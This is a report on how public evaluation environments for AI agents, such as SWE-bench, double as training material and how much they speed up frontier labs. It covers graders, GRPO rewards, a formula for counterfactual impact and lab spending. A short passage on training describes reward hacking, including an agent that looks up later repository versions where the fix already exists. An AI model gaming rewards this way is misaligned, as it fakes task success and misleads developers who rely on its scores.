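# How much public evaluation environments for AI agents speed up AI progress

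## How a test for AI agents becomes training material

A public evaluation environment is a set of tasks for AI agents, released for anyone to use, with software that runs the tasks and scores the results. An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. Universities, companies, non-profits and government institutes build these environments to find out what agents can do, and developers quote the scores when they release new models.

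The same package can also train agents. A team that publishes a good test of software engineering gives every developer a way to improve models at that skill, and may therefore speed up progress in the capability it set out to measure. The size of this effect depends on what the leading developers, usually called frontier labs, already have, since they build, buy and generate very large numbers of environments.

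### Tasks, environments and graders

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that the field has no settled vocabulary. They define a task as an instruction to an agent together with a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. The grader may be a program, a suite of software tests or a second model. They define an environment as the software setting in which the agent attempts the task, such as a code repository, or an imitation of Airbnb's website where the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. An imitation website can have hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has only one because setting up another repository is easy.

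A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A rollout does not necessarily train a model, as AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* points out. Training begins when a developer uses the results to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL, the grader's score is called the reward.

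### One bug report from start to finish

Many software tasks for agents follow a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They built their tasks from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss open-source code. Users report bugs there as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the tests with and without the human fix. They discarded any that would not install or that had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

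The small task `django__django-11099` shows the format. Django is a toolkit for building websites, and part of its code checks that a username contains only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported to the project, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that the check also accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The pattern behind the check ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested a pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z` instead.

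An agent that attempts this task receives Grosse's report and the whole Django codebase at its "base commit", the saved version the human programmer started from. It does not see the tests or the human fix. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises two agents' attempts. Both agents found the two places where the faulty pattern occurs and made the same edit. One first wrote trial scripts that crashed because they lacked Django settings, then tested the new pattern in isolation and submitted without running Django's test suite. The other confirmed the bug before editing any code and afterwards ran the project's 494 authentication tests, all of which passed.

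The grader takes a clean copy of the project at the base commit, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's edit and runs the tests. It then checks the results against two lists. To show that the bug is fixed, the agent's edit must pass the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human fix. It must also pass the "pass-to-pass" tests, which already passed before the fix, to show that it broke nothing else. The score is 1 if every test on both lists runs and passes, and 0 otherwise. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The 2026 survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* still defines the field's central task by these two lists.

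Only the behaviour of the final code counts, so the more careful agent gets no credit for its care. The agents also don't have to reproduce the human fix. Django's programmer in the end kept the old opening of the pattern and changed only its ending, but that version accepts exactly the same names as Grosse's, so a test of which names are accepted gives both the same result. Different correct fixes can be relied on to pass only if the tests are well written, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents SWE-bench tests that reject correct fixes.

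### Three uses of one task

To score a model, an evaluator runs it on every task and reports the share it resolves. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

A developer can train a model by RL on the same tasks, without changing them, by running them many times and feeding the scores into an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to the environment-building software OpenEnv, says the object that computes training rewards "doubles as the eval metric". Commercial buyers use such tasks much more for training than for testing. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber those for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

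The remaining use is imitation. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a strong model attempts the tasks, the grader identifies the attempts that resolved the issue, and a weaker "student" model learns to reproduce only those. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) contrasts this with an earlier project, Lingma SWE-GPT, which had no tests to run and had to filter attempts by rules of thumb, such as their resemblance to the human fix. Models can also imitate human fixes instead of another model's attempts. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 further pairs of issues and human fixes, from 37 projects outside the benchmark, and trained two models to write the fixes directly. Imitation is also technically easier than RL, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards it because large-scale RL is hard to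 set up.

### Why RL needs mixed results

A reward of 0 or 1 gives very little information about an attempt that may run to hundreds of steps. A widely used way of learning from it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops the second model and instead has the first attempt the same task several times, comparing each score with the group's average. Each attempt *i* with reward rᵢ receives an "advantage"

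Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. The training step then makes everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and everything it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far a single update may go.

Suppose a model attempts the username task 64 times, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and passes 4 times. The mean reward is 4/64, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26. The 64 advantages sum to zero, but each success affects training much more strongly than each failure. Every step of an attempt shares the same advantage, so if an agent writes three useless scripts before making a correct edit, training reinforces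 the scripts too.

If all 64 attempts pass, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all 64 fail. In either case, the attempts use computing time, but the task contributes nothing to the update of the model's weights. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of tasks a model always passes keeps growing during training, so the model learns less from each successive batch. The paper's method discards groups with uniform results and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Adding this step to a system that already had the paper's other improvements raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

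Discarding has a price. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts before a task yields at least one success and one failure, when the model's true chance of passing is p:

E[N] = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This gives 3 attempts when p is 50%, 16 at the example's 6.25%, 100 at 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The result is similar with groups of fixed size. If a model passes 1% of the time and each group has 64 attempts, it will fail every attempt in about 53% of groups.

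Practitioners have rules of thumb for how hard a training task should be. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the current model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one mentioned dropping a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. They disagreed about tasks with a 0% pass rate. One founder warned that such a task may be infeasible, while another interviewee suggested including some because they can become learnable later in the training run.

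How useful a public environment is for training therefore depends on the model, and that usefulness eventually ends as models improve. A benchmark that no model can solve may be excellent for measurement, because it leaves room for progress, but it supplies almost no reward signal until models improve by other means. A benchmark that models always solve is useless for both measurement and training. Newer methods can get some training signal from tasks that a model always fails. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes one such method, ContextRL. When every attempt in a group fails, ContextRL uses the reference solution to write reports on the mistakes, then uses those reports to obtain successful attempts that the model can learn from.

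### What a release contains

Makers of public environments differ in how much they publish. A full release may have six parts, and RL does not need them all.

| Part | What it holds | Does RL need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task texts | The instruction, such as a bug report, and the starting state | Yes |
| Graders | Tests, answer keys or instructions for a judging model | Yes |
| Container images | Sealed copies of the system on which each task runs | Yes, but a developer can rebuild them |
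| Run software | Programs that start agents and collect scores | Yes, usually in a version built for training |
| Reference solutions | A known correct answer, such as the human fix | Not for GRPO; some newer methods and direct imitation use them |
| Human baselines | A record of how well and how quickly people do the task | No |

Container images are tedious to make because old code runs only with the right versions of its dependencies. Epoch AI describes the SWE-bench images as having three layers, with the 850 Django tasks sharing just 12 middle layers. It has also published a leaner set of images. Software for running the benchmark is public too, and Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* lets a user start an evaluation with a single command.

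Reference solutions carry a different risk, since a model may learn the answers in training and spoil the test. OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the username task, could write out the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. Human baselines give a score meaning, and although GRPO's formula doesn't use them, they can help whoever selects the tasks. When a model fails every attempt, the task may be hard or impossible, and a person who has solved it without seeing the answer shows that it is possible.

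### The work that remains

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, states the link between testing and training most directly. In a post urging people to build evaluations of beneficial skills such as defending computer networks, it writes that "a well-designed eval is most of the work to building an RL environment". The scoring rubric becomes the reward function and the test cases become the training tasks. BlueDot offers this as practical advice, without measurements to support it. The claim seems right for the task itself, since the SWE-bench format can serve as a reward unchanged, but BlueDot says too little about three things that matter for a whole training run.

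Training requires a stronger grader than evaluation does. An evaluator runs each task a few times and can read the odd results. In RL, a model makes thousands of attempts, and every update reinforces any reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a reward without solving the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and gave the example of an agent that looks up later versions of the repository, where the fix already exists. One founder said that closing such gaps takes "many many iterations".

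Training an agent can also require far more tasks than any evaluator has reason to write. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts, or attempts at tasks, in four weeks to train its Beam model. If it had used only SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, the model would have had to attempt each task more than 200,000 times on average. Most tasks would have stopped producing a mix of successes and failures long before that. A developer training at this scale needs tasks that span a range of difficulty, and it has to keep some of them out of training to get an honest score at the end.

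Training on a public environment also takes engineering work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, each in a container without internet access. Although the tasks were real and the reward was sound, the project failed, and the account gives the difficulty of the set-up as the first half of the explanation. This was one small team, and a frontier lab will have solved most of these problems already. But the developers best able to use a public environment are also the most likely to have something like it, so its release may help them less.

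Even if a developer trained on a public environment, the environment may not have sped anything up. That depends on what the developer would have had without the release. In the case of SWE-bench, Grosse's report, Django's fix and Django's tests were all public before anyone made a benchmark of them. Jimenez and colleagues stress that their pipeline works on any Python repository on GitHub with little human effort, although they built the installation set-up for each version of each project by hand. A lab with a few engineers to spare could have done the same, or paid one of the companies that now sell such tasks.

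## How to estimate the difference a public environment makes

Nobody can observe what a developer would have had without a particular release, so any estimate of the difference it made rests on assumptions. The formula below illustrates how much the estimate depends on each assumption. It is original to this report, and its inputs are round guesses.

### A formula and two cases

Suppose a lab has N useful tasks for training agents in some domain, and n of them come from a public environment. Replaceability, r, is the share of the public tasks' contribution that the lab would otherwise have built, bought or generated itself. The letter e stands for the percentage rise in the pace of progress when the lab has 1% more tasks. Claw-back, k, is the part of an early gain that the lab loses later because the easy improvements have already gone. The net gain in pace is roughly

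e × (1 − r) × (n/N) × (1 − k)

The fraction n/N is the size of the release relative to the lab's stock of tasks. Multiplying it by 1 − r keeps only the share of the release that the lab would otherwise have lacked. Multiplying by e converts those extra tasks into a faster pace of work, and multiplying by 1 − k removes the share of the gain that the lab loses later. A lab that works 1% faster for a year finishes the year a little under four days further ahead than it would have been.

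With e = 0.2 and k = 0.5, we can start with a crowded domain such as fixing software bugs. An evaluator publishes 1,000 tasks, while the lab has a million and could have replaced 80% of what the new ones offer. A million is plausible, since the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software tasks with automatic checks at a single developer. The gain in pace is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.002%, which is about 10 minutes over a year.

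Now suppose the same 1,000 tasks cover a skill for which labs have only begun to collect material. The lab has 5,000 tasks in all and could have replaced only 30% of what the public ones contribute. The gain is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.4%, which is about 5 days a year in that domain. If the domain makes up 1% of AI progress, the overall gain is a little over an hour a year.

The formula is less exact when public tasks make up a large part of the stock. Without the release, the lab in the new domain would have had 4,300 tasks, so the release adds 16% to its stock, not 14%, and a more careful calculation gives 5.6 days. That error is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. A more serious simplification in both cases is the assumption that the tasks stay useful for a whole year. Tasks become less useful as models improve, and a set that stays useful for three months gives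 a quarter of the gain.

The replaceable tasks also save the lab money. In the crowded case, it doesn't have to pay for 800 tasks, which saves between $160,000 and $1.6 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report. This is a small amount for a leading lab, since Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

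Still, the lab can spend the money it saves. If it buys 800 other tasks in the same domain at the same price, it ends up with 1,000 more tasks than it would have had, and the gain rises from 10 minutes to about 53. So when an environment is highly replaceable, much of its benefit can come from whatever the lab buys next. The saving is smaller if the lab would have generated the tasks by machine for much less than a vendor charges, and it matters less if the lab is short of engineers or computing power rather than money.

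### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. It does not count the money saved.

| Change | Crowded domain, gain per year | New domain, gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 minutes | 5.1 days |
| e = 0.02 | 1 minute | 12 hours |
| e = 0.5 | 26 minutes | 13 days |
| r = 0 | 53 minutes | 7.3 days |
| r = 0.95 | 2.6 minutes | 9 hours |
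| k = 0 | 21 minutes | 10 days |
| k = 0.9 | 2 minutes | 1 day |
| N ten times larger | 1 minute | 12 hours |

The gain in the new domain is about 700 times the gain in the crowded one. Replaceability accounts for a factor of only 3.5, and the lab's existing stock of tasks accounts for the other 200. In the crowded domain, that stock is almost enough on its own to keep the gain small. Even with e at 0.5, no replaceability and no claw-back, the lab gains less than four and a half hours a year. The estimate for the new domain is far less certain. If e, r and k all take their least favourable values in the table, the gain falls from 5 days to about 10 minutes. To judge whether a release will speed up a lab, it therefore makes sense to find out first how many comparable tasks the lab has, because the other inputs matter much only if it has few.

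After the size of the stock, e is the input that most needs evidence. The evidence is indirect, because researchers publish how more tasks affect test scores, not how they affect the pace of progress. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a model by self-play, in which one model makes repair problems for another, starting from 101, 400 or 1,000 source tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%. Roughly ten times as many tasks raised the score by 1.3 percentage points, or about 4% of its starting value. That averages 0.017% for each 1% more tasks, less than a tenth of the value of e in the two cases. Self-play probably makes the figure low, because a system that turns old problems into new ones needs fewer source tasks. The extra tasks brought no steady gain on TerminalBench, which tests work at the command line, where the scores were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%.

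*Agent-World* (2026) reports a much steeper rise. As the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978, the average score on four tests of tool use, meaning the operation of other software, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the score on a test of web search rose from 7% to 47%. Scores jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, after which the gains were smaller. The formula already accounts for some of this slowdown because it measures added tasks as a percentage of the existing stock, and 1,000 tasks are 20% of 5,000 but only 0.1% of a million. If e itself also falls as the stock grows, the crowded case is worth even less than 10 minutes.

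A value of e near zero would be hard to reconcile with how practitioners describe the past few years. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 to better RL environments. A lab that increases its stock of environments tenfold speeds up by 58% if e is 0.2, which fits that description, but by only 4% if e is 0.017. This is weak support for 0.2, because the essay offers a judgement rather than a measurement, but it does count against the lowest values. The essay also argues that the existing trend already includes further improvement in environments. The stock would therefore grow even without a public release, and the release's share of it falls month by month.

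Counting tasks can mislead, because a poor task may teach a model little or nothing. In *CodeMidas* (2026), researchers trained a model on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 carefully filtered coding tasks, and scores rose with the number of tasks. The smaller filtered set also compared well with a set of about 8,000 tasks sampled before filtering. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a higher score on a test of tool use than competing methods, with 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, far fewer than those methods used. It also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but adding 25 environments should help more than adding 10 anyway.

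Both N and n should therefore count only useful tasks, and a headline figure such as 800,000 may overstate how many a lab has. If each public task were worth five of the lab's own, the gain in the crowded case would still be only about 50 minutes, instead of 10.

### Why some of the gain may come back

The idea of claw-back comes from a 2023 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about agents built from language models. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, many cheap improvements to agents would be left for later investors, who would make them quickly. Making some of these improvements early would leave fewer to make later. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, half a day of that gain would be lost afterwards, and said he was sympathetic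 to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

The guess was about work on agents in general, so it applies only loosely to a set of tasks, but a similar mechanism operates there. Suppose a public environment teaches a model to navigate an unfamiliar code repository, a skill the lab's own tasks would have taught some months later. When the lab trains the model on those tasks, it already passes nearly all of them and learns little, so part of the lead disappears.

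Christiano also noted that claw-back must average zero over all kinds of progress, since bringing everything forward by one day brings the result forward by exactly one day. Some kinds of progress must then have a negative k, meaning that an early gain grows. He expected k to be positive where investment is low, because a neglected field can expand easily later, and negative where investment is already high. By that reasoning, k should differ between the two cases. Labs already spend heavily on software tasks, so k might be about 0 there, which raises the gain to 21 minutes. In the new domain, k might be 0.7, which lowers the gain to 3 days, still about 200 times the gain from software tasks.

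Others object that progress has momentum. An early success can attract money, staff and customers, which bring the next success sooner, so the gain compounds. With k at −0.5, the estimates for the two cases are about 32 minutes and 15 days. Christiano knew of this objection and thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed the other way, though he did not regard the question as settled. The money that labs have since put into environments is consistent with both views, because early gains may have attracted that money and it may now be using up the easy gains. A range for k that excludes negative values is probably too narrow.

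### "Someone else would do it"

The case for a high r is a version of a much older argument, that someone else would do the work anyway. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of an essay on such excuses, Glover (2003) describes a scientist who uses this argument to justify taking a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but is correct that someone else would otherwise do it.

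Writers on career choice turned this excuse into a method for measuring impact. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned down the job, a slightly less able applicant would take it and save nine, so she adds only one life a week. In the formula, r is 0.9. MacAskill reasons the same way about harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary, she does no extra harm to the climate, provided that she causes no more emissions than the engineer who would have had the job. An evaluator who publishes an environment can similarly argue that labs would have built the tasks anyway, and that the public gets a useful test.

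The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early years and later apologised for sometimes making it look too simple. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that replaceability shows a person's true impact to be smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and a large harm is still large if it is halved. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or only somebody worse, and whoever would have taken the job goes on to do something else.

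Substitutes for public tasks can fall short in the same ways. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a lab would have made its own version of a public environment. If that version arrived three months into the year and were 90% as good, it would replace on average only about 61% of the public environment's contribution that year (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9). The remaining gain is about 39%, nearly four times the 10% estimated from the 90% chance alone. Delay matters especially here because the aim is to estimate how much sooner a capability arrives.

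Economics offers a more disciplined way to think about r. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* analyzes how many extra jobs result when one more person enters an occupation. The newcomer pushes wages down slightly, so some other workers leave and employers hire slightly more people. The number of extra jobs is between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 if workers and employers respond equally strongly to the wage.

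The same reasoning carries over to tasks. Let s be how strongly vendors and in-house teams cut back when the price of tasks falls, and d how strongly labs increase their use. Then

r = s / (s + d)

If r is 0.8, suppliers respond four times as strongly as labs do, which is plausible where software can generate tasks in any quantity. Where only a few specialists can write the tasks, r could plausibly be 0.3, which means that labs respond more than twice as strongly as suppliers. One more applicant to a medical school with a fixed number of places adds no doctors. Similarly, a lab with a fixed amount of computing power may have to drop an old task for every new one it runs, in which case r would be 1. Other firms hire everyone who is good enough, which Kuhn calls threshold hiring in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. A lab that trains on every sound task it can find is in the same position,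 so a new task replaces nothing and r is close to 0. Economists seldom have reliable estimates of these responses even for ordinary occupations, and nobody has published any for tasks.

The comparison with jobs fails in one important respect, because any number of labs can use the same release at once, while only one person can hold a given job. If ten labs each save $160,000 to $1.6 million, together they save $1.6 million to $16 million. But ten labs that each move ahead by 10 minutes do not bring the frontier forward by 100 minutes. r and N also differ from lab to lab, so a figure for the best-supplied lab is a poor guide to the others.

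Replaceability is most misleading when many people rely on it at once. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when the first release alone does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the harm anyway, so this reasoning holds none of them responsible. Sempere proposes dividing the harm among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have acted. Each of the ten comes first in a tenth of the possible orders, and so is assigned a tenth of the harm.

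Sharing out the total can lead to bad decisions, though. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save. If a fifth person joins the rescue, an equal split credits each rescuer with 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten people alone elsewhere. But four rescuers would have been enough, so if the fifth joins them, those ten die needlessly. Parfit argued that the right measure for choosing what to do is the difference an act makes. He made an exception for cases such as two gunmen who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shot makes a difference, but each can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

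He later withdrew the exception. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that it is enough to consider single acts, if we judge them by their expected effects, given what the person has reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to expect that his shot will kill. For environments, r should therefore reflect the probability that someone else would supply the tasks, since an evaluator can rarely be certain of that. Parfit also separates the average effect of many acts from the effect of one more, which may shrink as their number grows. In his example, people pour water into a cart for thirsty men, and an extra pint helps until the cart is full, after which it spills. Another set of bug-fixing tasks likewise adds little, because there are already nearly enough of them.

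The expected effect of one release is therefore the right figure for an evaluator deciding about one release. A funder or institute setting policy for many releases needs a different calculation, in which n covers all the releases and r describes a world without any of them. A hundred releases like the one in the crowded case would contain 100,000 tasks and gain the lab about 17 hours a year if r stayed at 0.8. But r would probably be lower, since a lab that can easily replace one environment may struggle to replace a hundred. If r were 0.5, the lab would gain nearly two days a year.

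### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the tasks in a release, but people can also learn from it how to make more. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes 800,000 tasks made with two methods, one of which is essentially SWE-bench's method of turning GitHub pull requests into tasks. If publishing that method caused even 1% of those tasks to be made sooner, it contributed 8,000 tasks, more than three times the 2,294 in SWE-bench itself. Publishing a method makes little difference, though, if several teams were about to discover it anyway.

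A public environment can also give many research teams the same target and attract investment, and n includes neither effect. Christiano expected that information about AI capabilities would speed up progress mainly by attracting interest and money, and much less by improving the research itself. In a crowded domain, even a small effect of this kind would be much larger than the direct one. If a striking score on a public test led companies to spend enough to raise the pace of progress by 0.1%, the gain would be almost nine hours a year, about fifty times what the lab got from the tasks.

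## What frontier labs build in-house and buy

No frontier lab publishes how many tasks it has, although any estimate of what a public release adds depends on that number more than on anything else. Outsiders have to rely on interviews, analysts' estimates, leaked financial documents and the claims of companies that sell environments. All of this evidence suggests that the supply is large and growing fast, but estimates of a single lab's spending differ by a factor of ten or more.

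### Vendors and in-house teams

The closest thing to a market survey is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, from environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer, smaller AI developers such as Cursor). The interviewees are anonymous, several of the prices come from only one or two of them, and founders have reason to describe the market as booming. Still, unlike public announcements, the interviews include accounts from buyers as well as sellers.

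More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, have entered the same business. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' advantage is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire.

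Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind buy environments in different ways, though Kourabi and Patel present much of what follows as their belief, not as documented fact. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new vendor's first customer, offering an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on building environments. It probably wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall, and an active market also attracts investors whose money subsidises the product. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. It has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams buy their own environments and have mainly sought tasks in coding, machine learning and computer use, which means operating software through its ordinary interface. Google also owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't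 need to pay anyone to imitate them.

Labs build a growing share of their environments themselves. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain, who say labs do this to avoid vendors' margins, keep their training priorities secret and use their own expertise, especially in AI research. OpenAI is assembling an in-house team of human experts, and xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it was founded. Some labs also work with the companies whose software they want agents to use. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these companies probably help create environments or tasks, but the details are private.

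Labs care a great deal about secrecy. Scale AI was one of their largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, until Meta absorbed most of it. According to Kourabi and Patel, several labs then mostly stopped using Scale because Meta could have seen which data they wanted most. The two analysts also believe companies are buying defunct start-ups just for their private code, which they can turn into coding tasks. Vendors' sales therefore understate what labs have, and outsiders know least about the part that isn't counted.

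### What tasks and environments cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Environments that imitate websites are priced separately from the tasks. Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. A lab pays for a copy once and can reuse it for later models. If a copy is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher one.

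Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. One founder said seven figures or more was common, and a neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual prices, a contract of $1 million a quarter buys 500 to 5,000 tasks, so a public release of 1,000 tasks is about as large as one vendor's quarterly delivery to one customer. The vendor's tasks are also more likely to suit training, since labs order most of them for RL.

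Vendors can sell the same tasks to several labs or to only one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. Labs evidently value having tasks their rivals lack. A public environment cannot give any lab that advantage, but it can still help all of them improve.

Exclusivity also makes it harder to estimate how much money a public release saves. The range of $200 to $2,000 may include both exclusive and non-exclusive sales. If it mostly reflects exclusive sales, a non-exclusive copy of the same task would cost only about $40 to $500, so a lab that got a similar task free would save less.

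A high price does not guarantee that a task is useful, and labs probably have far fewer useful tasks than they have paid for. One lab researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors let an AI write the website and barely check it. Interviewees also said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One founder's company could not earn more because it could not produce good tasks any faster.

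### How much labs spend in total

The Information's September 2025 article *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. This is the figure people quote most often. The article is about teaching models to use workplace software such as Salesforce, Zendesk's customer support tools and Cerner's health records. The news site ForkLog, retelling the story in October 2025, instead wrote of rumours that Anthropic might spend up to $1 billion. Both reports describe a possible budget, not money spent. ForkLog also reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on environments and human experts together, and $8 billion by 2030.

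Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) gave a much lower estimate. The venture capital firm put Anthropic's spending on environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, based on vendors of coding and computer use environments, and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026. Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) reported that Wing also led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, an environment company. An investor in this market has more reason to exaggerate its size than to play it down, which makes the low figure more credible.

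The low figure also fits the other evidence. If Anthropic paid 12 vendors $1 million a quarter each, it would spend $48 million a year. If that spending grew three to five times, it would reach $144 million to $240 million, still far below $1 billion. Both estimates may be right if the larger one includes in-house teams, other domains and the cost of running the environments.

Anthropic could have afforded the larger sum by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's costs in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving them to customers. That left $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure alone, according to its securities filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*,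 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter (Josh You, Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At the third-quarter rate, $1 billion a year for environments would be about 2.5% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure.

Vendors' revenue is another measure of the market, but some of the figures are much more reliable than others. The most reliable come from financial documents that reporters saw for The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The Information's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup* (April 2026) cites one unnamed person for its figures on Fleet, a start-up that copies popular apps. Sacra's *micro1* gives the research firm's own estimate for micro1, which supplies experts to AI labs.

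| Company | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million, about 91% of it from makers of AI models | Company documents |
| Fleet | Late 2025 to April 2026 | From $1 million to over $60 million, annualized | One unnamed source |
| micro1 | End of 2025 to October 2026 | From $125 million to $1 billion, annualized | Outside estimate |

Mercor and micro1 earn money from many kinds of data work, so their total revenue doesn't show how much labs spend on environments. Fleet specialises in environments, but it calculates annualized revenue by multiplying the latest quarter by four, so its actual sales in that quarter were only a little over $15 million. Announcements of future spending are even weaker evidence, because they describe plans rather than sales. For example, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that micro1 has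 said it will spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments.

These totals give a rough check on how many tasks a lab might have. At $200 to $2,000 each, $48 million buys between 24,000 and 240,000 tasks, and $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million. Purchases alone would reach the million bug-fixing tasks assumed earlier for a crowded domain only if a lab spent at the upper end of the estimates, so that figure is realistic only if the lab also generates tasks by machine.

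If the lab has only 100,000 useful tasks in the domain and the other assumptions are unchanged, the gain from 1,000 public tasks rises from about 10 minutes a year to about 105 minutes. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A lab with that many tasks would gain about seven hours a year. The direct effect in a crowded domain is therefore small even if the estimate of the lab's stock is far off.

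### How much compute a task uses

A lab also has to pay for the computing power to train on each task, and this cost affects how much it should spend on the task's quality. The best-known estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering tasks to labs.

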